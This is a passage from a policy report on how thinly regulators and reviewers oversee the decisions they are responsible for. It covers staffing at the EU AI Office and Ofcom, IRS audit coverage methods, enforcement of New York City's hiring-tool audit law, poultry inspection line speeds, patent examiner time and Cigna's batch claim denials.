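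Other facilities improved their compliance by 73%, according to Talking Biz News, and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have to carry out 210 more inspections to get the same improvement as one press release produced. At 38 visits a year, one inspector would need five and a half years to do them. Nearby facilities improved more than they would have if OSHA had inspected each of them, according to the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy.

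The figure of 210 is less certain than the direction of the effect. Johnson told Safety+Health that it depends on some assumptions, and it applies to press releases about severe violations, not to publicity in general. The evidence suggests that employers act because they fear costly responses from their own workers. The American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might therefore reduce the effect, although social media could partly compensate.

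Publicity increases the effect of each inspection, so a regulator that publicised its findings well could improve compliance without changing its staffing ratio or inspection interval. Publicity cannot replace inspectors altogether, because OSHA has nothing to announce until an inspector finds a serious violation.

### Staffing at AI and online safety regulators

The European Commission's AI Office supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Its full enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Earlier that year, the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. More than 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds.

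Dividing all 140 staff by the number of companies would overstate oversight capacity. OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) describes a mandate broader than enforcement, and the European Commission lists six units, including one for "Excellence in AI and Robotics". The office's staff include economists and administrative assistants. The two units that handle compliance and the risks of advanced models together employ 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027.

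The number of companies is less certain. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the Office sent requests for information to over 30 providers of general-purpose models. If 30 companies are in scope, the Office has 2.4 staff per company, or roughly one per company counting only the safety unit's technical specialists. That is far more than is usual in workplace safety, and closer to the level of resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

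Many people who follow the Office nevertheless consider it understaffed. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the two units. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The planned expansion would bring the two units to about 111.

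These views are compatible with the generous ratio because the work per company differs so much. A safety inspector may finish inspecting a small workplace in a day, while a team could need months to evaluate an advanced model for its usefulness in cyberattacks and build a legal case that will survive a challenge. Until the Office has completed some evaluations, nobody can reliably estimate $v$ and convert the Office's ratio into an interval.

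Authorities in the member states will enforce much of the rest of the AI Act, including rules for the companies and public bodies that use high-risk systems. Some of those rules do not apply until December 2027, so the number of organisations these authorities will regulate, which is needed to calculate the ratio, is not yet settled.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has the opposite problem from the AI Office. It enforces the Online Safety Act, which covers more than 100,000 services (Griffiths, 2026, *Making life safer online*). Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2025) lists 283 staff in its Online Safety Group on 30 November 2025, or one for about 350 services. But two days later, a minister told Parliament that Ofcom had about 550 full-time online safety staff, which would be one for about 180 services (Narayan, 2025, *Internet*).

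The two figures probably cover different teams. In *Ofcom*, an earlier ministerial answer, Clark (2025) explained that the Group's 189 posts in 2023/24 excluded people in the legal, enforcement and research teams who also worked on online safety. Narayan's answer places all 550 in the "online safety directorate", but both figures could be right if that includes those other teams. Comparing the 189 with the 550 would suggest that staff nearly tripled in under two years, whereas the Group itself grew by 50%.

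In these answers, Ofcom does not give a separate figure for technical staff in online safety. Across all its work, including telecoms and broadcasting, it had over 100 technology experts in 2025, 60 of whom focused on AI, according to Wired-Gov's *Ofcom's Strategic Approach to AI, 2025/26*. Even if all of its technology experts worked on online safety, there would be about one for every 1,000 services.

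| Regulator | Date | Staff | Technical staff | In scope | Staffing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace safety, federal and state | 2025 | 1,651 inspectors | no separate figure | 12 million workplaces | 1 per 7,270 |
| EU AI Office, compliance and safety units | 2026 | 71 | most of the 40 or more in the safety unit | over 30 providers | 2.4 per provider |
| Ofcom, Online Safety Group | November 2025 | 283 | over 100 in all of Ofcom | over 100,000 services | 1 per 350 |
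| Ofcom, minister's figure | December 2025 | about 550 | over 100 in all of Ofcom | over 100,000 services | 1 per 180 |

The American row counts only inspectors, while the European and British rows include lawyers, policy staff and others who may never examine a company. The table therefore makes the AI Office and Ofcom look better staffed for inspections than they are.

Ofcom investigated nearly 100 services in the year to March 2026, according to its *The Office of Communications Annual Report and Accounts* (2026). At that rate, it would take about 1,000 years to investigate every service it regulates, but this average is even less meaningful than OSHA's. More than 80 of the services investigated were pornography sites, which Ofcom had singled out for checks on users' ages. Ofcom also directly supervises 40 of the highest-profile services, and Griffiths says that tens of thousands of the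 others do not pose high risks.

The ratio also depends on whether the regulator counts companies or services. AVS Group, which Ofcom fined, runs 18 adult websites, and four other companies under investigation run 34 between them. If Ofcom counted companies instead of services, it would have fewer organisations in scope and a better staffing ratio, but the same amount of work.

### When the organisations stay the same and the decisions multiply

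Suppose a national inspectorate has 20 inspectors and oversees 100 benefits agencies. Inspectors visit each agency once a year and read 200 claim files there. Each agency takes 100,000 decisions a year, so the inspectors read 0.2% of them. All the agencies then automate, and each takes 10 million decisions a year. There is still one inspector for every five agencies, and inspectors still visit each agency once a year, but they now read 0.002% of the decisions.

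| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies per inspector | 5 | 5 |
| Inspection interval | 1 year | 1 year |
| Decisions per inspector | 500,000 | 50 million |
| Share of decisions read | 0.2% | 0.002% |

The ratio could improve while scrutiny declines. If the 100 agencies merged into 50, each inspector would have half as many agencies to oversee, but the number of decisions would stay the same. Ofcom treats a small discussion forum as one service, the same as a platform like Facebook, which logged over 180 million moderation decisions in the EU in six months.

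Counting organisations is easier to defend when inspectors examine the system that makes the decisions, because they need to find a faulty rule only once, however many errors it causes. Online safety regulation largely works this way. Ofcom looks at whether platforms' systems and processes protect users, and has no power to resolve individual complaints about online safety. In television and radio, by contrast, it assessed all 65,968 complaints it received in the year to March 2026.

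Inspecting systems takes different skills from reading files, so a regulator may need to replace some inspectors with engineers without changing its total headcount. This is a good reason to report technical staff separately. The tests must also cover the unusual cases where a system is likely to go wrong, and a random sample of 200 files may contain none of them.

The regulator also has to know that the system exists. Ofcom's rules are broadly neutral about technology, and Ofcom (2026) says that firms can deploy AI without its approval if they are confident they can do so responsibly. This saves firms and the regulator much paperwork, but a firm can then automate a process without the regulator knowing. If one of the invented agencies switched to new software the week after an inspection, it could make nearly 10 million decisions before the next visit.

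## Audit coverage rates, with tax authorities as the main case

Tax returns are well suited to measuring audit coverage because a tax authority knows how many returns it received and records every audit it opens. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publishes its rates by income and by type of return. These rates still depend heavily on which returns the IRS includes in the total and what it counts as an audit.

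### How the IRS calculates coverage

The IRS calculates audit coverage for a tax year by dividing the number of returns it has audited or is still auditing by the number filed. For tax year 2022, 42,191 individual returns reported at least $10 million in total positive income, which is income before subtracting losses. By the end of September 2024, the IRS had closed audits of 355 of these returns and was working on another 1,312, according to its *Data Book, 2024* (2025). That makes 1,667 audits, or coverage of 4.0%.

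This figure was provisional because the IRS generally has three years after someone files a return to assess more tax, and it keeps opening audits during that time. The IRS's *Examination coverage rates in the 2022 Data Book* (2023) calls each published rate a "snapshot" and treats a year's rate as final only when the three years are up. The latest year with final rates in the 2025 Data Book is 2021, and the IRS's *Compliance presence* gives those rates.

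| Total positive income | Tax year 2020 | Tax year 2021 | Tax year 2022, by September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million or more | 8.8% | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| $5 million to $10 million | 2.3% | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| $1 million to $5 million | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.1% |

For the highest incomes, the audit rate did fall from 8.8% to 6.6%, continuing a decline from 13.6% for tax year 2012 and 9.2% for 2018. The drop to 4.0% is not yet evidence of a further decline, because the IRS had until 2026 to open more audits. For incomes of $1 million to $5 million, the incomplete rate for 2022 had already passed the final rate for 2021, so coverage of that group has risen.

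Early figures also overstate how much the IRS focuses on poor taxpayers. By September 2024, it had finished 83% of the audits it had opened on 2022 returns reporting less than $25,000 of income, but only 21% of those it had opened on returns reporting $10 million or more. Audits of high-income returns start later and take longer, so coverage of those returns rises most over the three years.

The IRS used to calculate coverage differently, by dividing the audits it closed in a fiscal year by the returns filed in the previous calendar year. In fiscal year 2011 it closed 1,564,690 audits of individuals, who had filed 140.8 million returns in 2010, for a rate of 1.11%, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *What’s an Audit, Anyway?*. The method relies on most audits closing soon after the return arrives. The IRS's *Examination coverage and recommended additional tax after examination*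 explains that the agency dropped the method with the 2019 Data Book because audits were no longer closing that quickly, partly because it had more returns and fewer staff. Between 2010 and 2019 the number of revenue agents, who audit financial records, fell from 13,879 to 8,526, and the number of returns per agent rose by 79%.

The choice of method still makes a large difference. People and businesses filed about 213 million returns for tax year 2022, most of them during 2023. The older method divides the 505,514 audits closed in fiscal year 2024 by that number, which gives 0.24%. The current method gave 0.16% for the same returns at the same date. It counts only audits of that tax year's returns, but its figure takes years to settle. The older method produces a figure immediately but mixes audits of returns from several years.

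The older method can give a badly misleading coverage rate when volumes change quickly. Suppose the invented benefits agency's reviewers always examine the previous year's decisions. In the first year of automation, they examine the 100,000 claims that clerks decided the year before, so the older method gives 100% coverage. That same year, the agency's software makes 10 million decisions, and the reviewers will be able to examine only 1% of them the following year.

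### The average and the audits behind it

Audit coverage for all individual returns is 0.36%, according to Big Ideas for Small Business, which took the figure from the 2025 Data Book. That figure pools tax years 2015 to 2023, while the previous edition pooled 2014 to 2022 and gave 0.40%. Some of the decline occurs because the newer figure replaces 2014, whose audits were finished, with 2023, whose audits had barely begun.

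Some low-paid workers are audited at higher rates than people who earn far more. By September 2024 the IRS had audited 0.74% of 2022 returns that claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. That was about 12 times the rate for people with incomes of $100,000 to $200,000. Returns claiming the credit made up 55% of all the individual returns audited. That share will shrink as the IRS audits more of richer people's 2022 returns, but the overall audit rate doesn't show how many of the audits fall on low-paid workers.

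The coverage rate also counts a letter asking for one document the same as a long examination of a company's accounts. In fiscal year 2024 the IRS conducted 78% of its audits by mail and recommended $6.0 billion in additional tax from them, or about $15,000 per audit. It conducted the other 22% in person and recommended $23.0 billion, or about $206,000 per audit. An authority that replaced its in-person audits with letters could raise its coverage rate while finding far less unpaid tax.

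Corporate audits were 1.5% of the audits closed in fiscal year 2025 but produced about 45% of the recommended tax, according to Morgan Lewis' *Corporate Audits Remain High-Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts and Smaller Year-End Workforce* (2026). The 281 audits of corporations with assets of at least $20 billion accounted for $8.6 billion of the recommended tax. This is a good reason to weight audit coverage by the money at stake, and an agency might weight its decisions the same way. However, the recommended amounts are an unreliable basis for such weights, because corporations had not agreed to $8.7 billion of the $12.0 billion that auditors said they owed, and some of it may never be collected.

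### "Real" and "unreal" audits

The IRS also checks returns by computer. Its Automated Underreporter Program compares what people declare with what employers, banks and others report paying them, and the IRS contacts those whose figures do not match. Its Automated Substitute for Return Program uses the same reports to draw up a return for someone who has not filed one. The IRS does not count either as an audit.

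| Fiscal year 2025 | Cases closed | Additional tax | Tax per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 497,621 | $26.8 billion | $53,900 |
| Mismatch cases | 987,460 | $5.9 billion | $6,000 |
| Substitute returns | 592,773 | $2.9 billion | $4,900 |

Including both programmes would more than quadruple the number of checks, to 2.08 million. But the number of cases is a poor guide to what the programmes achieve. The IRS closed 442,633 substitute-return cases in fiscal year 2024 and assessed only $82 million from them. The next year it closed a third more cases and assessed about 35 times as much.

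The National Taxpayer Advocate, an official within the IRS who represents taxpayers' interests, calls traditional audits "real" and most of the agency's other contacts with taxpayers "unreal". In a real audit, the IRS can examine any books and records that bear on whether a return is correct. Unreal audits include mismatch cases, substitute returns, arithmetic corrections, and identity and wage checks. In fiscal year 2016, the IRS conducted slightly more than a million real audits, a coverage rate of 0.7%, and about 8.5 million unreal ones, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *“Real” vs. “Unreal” Audits and Why This Distinction Matters*. Counting both raises the coverage rate to over 6%.

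The definition matters most for people on ordinary incomes. The Advocate's staff calculated both rates for fiscal year 2010, leaving out substitute returns and millions of notices that, according to the IRS, told people about a credit they had failed to claim.

| Income | Real audits only | Real and unreal audits |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | about 1% | 6.9% |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 0.6% | 7.3% |
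| Over $10 million | 13.1% | 21.4% |

On the narrow definition, the richest taxpayers were about 13 times as likely to face a check as those earning under $100,000, compared with three times as likely on the broad definition.

The Advocate asked the IRS to include unreal audits in its coverage rate. She argued that the public should see all of the agency's compliance work, and that publishing it might deter cheating. Her greater concern was taxpayers' rights. The law restricts repeat examinations, but because an unreal audit does not legally count as an examination, the IRS can follow it with a real audit of the same return. People who receive unreal audits also have weaker rights of appeal. Someone who receives a notice correcting an arithmetic error must respond within 60 days or lose the chance to go to the Tax Court without paying first. Most people who receive unreal audits have low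 or middle incomes, and they are the least able to pay for a representative.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Audit Rates* reports that the IRS rejected all of the Advocate's recommendations. The agency said that an audit means inspecting someone's financial information, that it already published the number of automated cases separately, and that most mismatches involve a single issue that does not justify the burden of a full audit. It also said that people in the mismatch and substitute-return programmes could already appeal. The Advocate replied that time limits can prevent appeals in mismatch cases. She accepted that correcting simple arithmetic need not count as an audit, and proposed counting any examination that requires the taxpayer to supply documents.

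The Advocate's case for stronger rights does not depend on how the IRS calculates coverage. A combined rate would be a misleading measure of scrutiny because a mismatch check can detect only income that someone else has reported. The IRS received almost 4.6 billion such reports in fiscal year 2024, so a salaried worker has little chance of hiding wages, but there may be no report to match against the income of a trader paid in cash. Publishing the two rates side by side for each income group, as the Advocate did for 2010, avoids this problem.

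Another reason to keep them apart is that a mismatch notice sent without anyone examining the case is itself an automated decision, and it can be wrong, as Centrelink's letters were. An agency that counted such notices only as checks would appear to be doing more oversight, even though it had also created more decisions that need oversight.

The invented agency would face the same choice if its software compared all 10 million decisions with payroll records and sent 300,000 letters about mismatches, while its reviewers examined 100,000 other files. It could report coverage of 1% by counting only the files, 4% by adding the letters, or 100% by counting every comparison.

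### What happened when the IRS lost staff

The IRS used money from the Inflation Reduction Act to hire thousands of enforcement staff in 2024, then lost more enforcement staff in 2025 than it had gained. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, traced the effects in a 2026 report. The figures below come from two articles about that report, the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* and Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025*.

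| Fiscal year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination and collection staff at year end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| Audits started, incomes over $400,000 | 35,000 | 58,000 | 43,000 |
| Audits started, partnerships | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 |
| Revenue from audits | $7.1 billion | $10.0 billion | $6.5 billion |

By January 2026 the number of staff had fallen further, to 17,517. According to TIGTA (2026), the IRS lost about 33% of its revenue agents, who do the most demanding audits.

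The Journal of Accountancy reports that the IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal year 2025 than in 2024. Taxgirl's approximate counts show a smaller drop of 21%, from 387,000 to 307,000, but the two sources may cover different sets of audits. Officials in the division for small businesses and the self-employed told TIGTA that they stopped opening audits in March 2025 because they did not know what resources they would have.

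The IRS closed 497,621 audits, down less than 2% from 505,514, in a year when it lost 28% of its examination and collection staff. Under the older method of calculating coverage, it would have reported almost no change. An audit can take years, so most of the audits that close soon after a staff cut began before it. An office that is losing staff can also keep up its closures for a while by starting fewer new audits. Morgan Lewis notes that a backlog of corporate audits has been building since 2020, with more cases in process and fewer closed.

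Under the current method, the cuts will take even longer to show up in the coverage rate. Most people filed their tax year 2024 returns during 2025, and the IRS generally has until 2028 to audit them. On its present schedule, it will publish a final coverage rate for those returns around mid-2029. The number of audits started gives a much earlier warning, and an agency that wants to know whether scrutiny is keeping pace should report it alongside coverage.

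New staff take time to increase the number of audits. Partnership audits are complex, and the IRS started 66% fewer of them in fiscal year 2024 even as its enforcement staff grew by a third. TIGTA attributed the decline partly to a reorganisation and delays in training.

Unlike closures, revenue from audits fell immediately, by 35%. WNYC's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* attributes this to the staff cuts and reports that the lost revenue exceeded the savings. The cuts probably explain much of the fall, but one year's revenue is weak evidence of how much, because it can depend on a few very large cases. The tax that auditors recommended for corporations has ranged from $6.1 billion to $18.5 billion a year since 2020.

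Frank Bisignano, the IRS's chief executive, told lawmakers that technology was helping the agency choose its audits more efficiently. If so, the IRS could find as much unpaid tax as before with lower coverage. Closed audits do not show this yet, since the recommended tax per audit fell from about $57,000 to $54,000 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. But the drop is weak evidence against his claim, because the IRS had selected many of those returns before any recent improvement.

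The IRS's automated collection system, which pursues tax that people are already known to owe, brought in 88% more per employee in fiscal year 2025, but TIGTA warned against reading this as a simple improvement. The IRS had restarted notices that it paused during the pandemic, and the calculation divided a whole year's revenue by the number of staff left at the end of the year. The notices included about 3.2 million to people who had not filed returns, compared with none two years earlier, according to the CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025*. A coverage rate that counted these notices could have risen while auditors were leaving.

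### What an additional audit is worth

The IRS estimates that people and businesses underreported their tax by $539 billion for tax year 2022. Audits brought in $6.5 billion in fiscal year 2025, about 1% of that amount. Like workplace inspections, audits this rare matter mostly because they affect what people pay later, without another audit.

*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect using internal IRS records of audit costs and revenue. It found that each dollar spent auditing returns for 2010 to 2014 initially raised $2.17 on average. For taxpayers between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of income, whose audits cost more but uncover much more, each dollar raised $3.20.

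An agency that audits the best cases first should find less and less, so its average return does not show what one more audit would bring in. To estimate the return on additional audits, the researchers used a 40% reduction in audits between tax years 2010 and 2014. The audits the IRS gave up would have raised about as much as the average audit and cost less, because of economies of scale. Cutting them therefore lost more revenue per dollar saved than the average audit raised per dollar spent.

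The researchers then looked at taxpayers the IRS had picked at random for audit, a group it also uses to estimate how often returns are wrong. As in the Californian study of workplace inspections, random selection avoids the bias that targeting would introduce. In the years after an audit, these taxpayers paid additional tax worth at least three times what the audit had raised. Including those payments, Boning and colleagues estimate that an additional dollar spent on auditing raises more than $12 from taxpayers in the top tenth of incomes and $5 from those in the bottom half.

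This is strong evidence that the IRS audited too little in those years if its aim was to raise revenue. Coverage of the highest incomes has roughly halved since then. The estimate may be low, because it counts later payments only from the people audited, not from others who become more careful when they hear about audits. The estimate also suggests another delay in the effects of the staff cuts. If the cuts caused all of the $3.5 billion fall in audit revenue, and the missing audits would have had the usual effect on later payments, the government would lose more than $10 billion in later payments over the following years.

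The $12 figure does not apply to checks on software, because it depends on taxpayers remembering the audit and filing more honestly the next time.

### Hiring tools in New York City

The IRS calculates its audit coverage rate as a share of returns filed, so the rate leaves out people who never file. The IRS can find many of them because employers and banks report what they paid. New York City has no equivalent information for its law on automated hiring tools, so nobody knows how many employers a coverage rate for that law should include.

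Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year for racial and gender bias, publish the results and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different obligations, and each decides for itself whether the law applies.

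For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found bias audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The share of covered employers that had published the required audit could be anywhere from 4.6%, if all 391 used tools covered by the law, to 100%, if only those 18 did. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases in which an employer has published nothing and an outsider cannot tell whether it is breaking the law, has decided that the law does not apply, or uses no covered tool. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

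The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and the students may have missed some well-hidden audits. But Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every audit published under the law and had found only 44 reports by November 2024.

The published audits are also unlikely to be typical. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination in US employment law. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then chosen not to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, because publishing it could invite a lawsuit.

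In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 were genuine, the department's detection rate was about 6%.

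Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department had picked the 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published audits. This method could not have found an employer that had published nothing. The department relied on complaints to find the rest, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Rejected applicants who do not know that software was involved also have no reason to call.

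The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, the department declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

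## Review time per case and what reviewers catch

Full coverage can be very shallow, and American poultry plants are an extreme example. Federal law requires a government inspector to examine every bird carcass, so coverage is 100% no matter how fast the line moves.

### Poultry inspection in under half a second

The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, lets chicken plants in its New Poultry Inspection System process up to 140 birds a minute. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026), a rule proposed in February, would raise the limit to 175. An inspector stands at the end of the line, just before the chiller. If there is one inspector per line, as the wording implies, that person has an average of 0.43 seconds per bird at the current limit and would have 0.34 seconds at the new one. Several birds may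 be in view at once, so each may be visible for longer, but the inspector's average time per bird would be the same. At the new limit, 84,000 birds would pass that inspector in eight hours.

Inspection time per bird depends as much on the number of inspectors as on line speed. An older system, which some plants still use, also allows 140 birds a minute but has four inspectors on the line, so each inspects 35 birds a minute, or one every 1.7 seconds. A plant that switched to the new system could therefore cut inspection time per bird by three-quarters without changing its line speed or coverage rate. The 2026 proposal would cut the remaining time by a fifth.

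FSIS argues that the inspector's job has become easier. In the older systems, inspectors look for diseased or damaged birds and tell plant employees what to trim. In the new one, plant employees sort, wash and trim the birds first, so most that reach the inspector should pass. This is a fair reason for a shorter review, although those employees are judging their own company's birds.

The better the plant's employees sort the birds before inspection, the more likely the inspector may be to miss a bad one that gets through, because people are worse at spotting things they rarely see. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

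The main evidence that faster lines are safe comes from a study that FSIS commissioned and Cox published in 2021. It covered all 97 chicken plants that used the new system between July 2018 and July 2019, including some that had waivers to run at up to 175 birds a minute. Neither *Salmonella* on carcasses nor violations of food safety rules were significantly more common at the plants with waivers.

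FSIS granted waivers only to plants with at least a year in the new system, an acceptable *Salmonella* record and no recent enforcement action. This weakens the comparison, because these plants' better practices could have hidden any harm from faster lines. FSIS now proposes to drop those conditions and let every plant in the system run at 175 birds a minute, relying on the inspector in charge to slow any line where contamination is not under control. Several plants with waivers also ran at only 140 to 160 birds a minute, so the study provides less evidence about the effects of running at 175.

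The study also did not measure what inspectors catch. Inspectors cannot see *Salmonella* however long they look, so test results for it show how clean a plant is. Violation records depend partly on what inspectors notice, so recorded violations could fall if rushed inspectors noticed less. The evidence suggests that well-run plants can go somewhat faster without more *Salmonella*, but it does not show how many visibly defective birds inspectors miss at either speed.

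The National Chicken Council, an industry group, reports in *NCC Submits Comments Supporting USDA Proposal to Increase Chicken Line Speeds* (2026) that *Salmonella* illnesses per million pounds of chicken eaten have fallen by 9.2% since 2017. But plants with waivers produced only a third of the country's chicken in 2024, and a national trend does not isolate their effect from everything else that changed.

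The Consumer Federation of America (2026) argues that the rule would lift speed limits without adding any food safety protections, when poultry already causes a growing share of foodborne illness. Unions fear more injuries among plant workers. FSIS replies that it has no legal power to regulate those workers' safety, and that a study of plants with waivers found no link between line speed and the risk of muscle and joint disorders. The study found that the risk depended on how many pieces each worker handled per minute, which the faster plants kept down by adding staff or slowing particular jobs. Critics cited in Bloomberg Government's *USDA Line Speed Plan Tests Guardrails of Worker Safety Agency* (2026) say the plants in the study were fully staffed, unlike most plants.

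That finding is also relevant to inspection. A plant can speed up its line and hire more people to trim the birds, so that each handles as many as before. But if there is only one government inspector at the end of the line, that inspector's load rises in proportion to the line's speed.

The comment period closed on 20 April 2026, and FSIS was still working towards a final rule in July, according to the National Chicken Council's *OIRA Releases 2026 Regulatory Plan and Unified Agenda* (2026). Existing waivers remain in force until FSIS finishes the rule, and unions have said they are ready to sue. A companion proposal would remove the limit of 1,106 pigs an hour for pork plants in a similar system but keep the inspection of every carcass, according to FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026). Those plants would then have no fixed minimum inspection time per carcass either.

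### What patent examiners do with fewer hours

Fast and slow poultry plants differ in many ways besides speed. Watching the same reviewers handle similar cases with different amounts of time would give better evidence about review time. The US Patent Office allows something close to this comparison, because it gives examiners fewer hours per application each time it promotes them.

A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new, useful and not obvious, and spends 19 hours on an average application. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who cannot find and explain a reason to reject it must grant the patent. Finding a reason takes time. To reject an invention as obvious, for example, an examiner may have to find several earlier documents and show why a skilled person would have combined them.

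Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, tracked about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Each promotion cut the time an examiner had for each application by roughly 10 to 15%. The researchers compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so a lifelong tendency to be generous or strict could not explain the results. Supervisors also generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners were not simply getting better inventions.

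The table gives the hours allotted at grades from GS-7 (junior) to GS-14 (senior), in one of the most complex fields and one of the simplest. The last two columns cover all fields and show how many percentage points higher the share of applications granted was than at GS-7.

| Grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Rise in grants | Rise after allowing for years of experience |
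|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Halving the hours thus went with a rise in grants of 10 to 19 percentage points. Overall, examiners granted 68% of applications.

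Promotion changes more than hours, and Frakes and Wasserman tested several other explanations for the rise in grants. The grant rate jumped at each promotion and, for examiners who stayed at a grade long enough, eventually fell. If experience made examiners more generous, the rate would have climbed steadily between promotions. Higher pay is an unlikely cause, because examiners also get raises while they stay at the same grade. The two most senior promotions reduce supervision as well as hours, but grants also rose after the earlier promotions, which leave supervision unchanged.

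To assess whether the extra patents from the higher grant rate were good ones, the researchers looked at how examiners worked. After promotion, examiners searched less for earlier inventions, judging by the share of a patent's references that came from the examiner rather than the applicant. They also made fewer rejections for obviousness, the kind that takes the most time.

The most direct test of quality used inventions whose owners had also applied for patents in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. American patents from promoted examiners were less likely to have been granted by those two offices, which suggests that the extra patents were weaker than average. The foreign decisions serve as an imperfect second review, because patent law differs somewhat between countries.

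Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours per case as a GS-7 examiner, the grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points. They extrapolate from individual promotions, assuming that examiners throughout the office would respond to extra time in the same way. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, and it is strong evidence that experienced professionals can be short of time even with a dozen or more hours per case.

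*Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019) concludes that longer patent examinations would save more in later legal and application costs than they would cost in examiners' pay. In it, Frakes and Wasserman redid a 2001 calculation by the law professor Mark Lemley, using their own estimates of what extra time achieves. Lemley had argued that more careful examination wasn't worth its cost, because few patents ever matter commercially and it is cheaper to let the courts examine those few closely.

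Examiners erred towards granting patents because of the presumption in favour of granting. Reviewers who run out of time tend to leave in place whatever outcome requires no work from them, which at the Patent Office is a grant. In the invented benefits agency, that outcome would be the software's recommendation, so rushed reviewers would leave wrong refusals in place as readily as wrong awards.

### Cigna's batches of denials

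At the American health insurer Cigna, doctors could deny a claim with almost no work. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

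PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is Cigna's list of tests and treatments and the conditions for which it will pay for each one. Software flags any claim that does not match the list, and a doctor then signs the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds. According to an internal spreadsheet, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, and another handled more than 80,000. Former employees said the doctors did not open the patients' files.

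One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, was a doctor, and the test had confirmed that he had a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no previously documented deficiency, although the test was meant to detect one. An external reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

PxDx mostly replaced automatic payment rather than careful review. A former executive who helped create it said Cigna had been paying many low-cost claims because reviewing them cost more than the bills. Denying a claim the usual way, with a review by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to PxDx a nervous system test that it had always paid for without review. It expected to deny 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. The claims would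 still go unexamined, but they could now be denied automatically, and patients rather than the insurer would bear the cost of any mistake.

Few of those mistakes would be discovered later, since Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. If that held for the 300,000 denials, 285,000 patients would have had no review beyond the doctor's signature.

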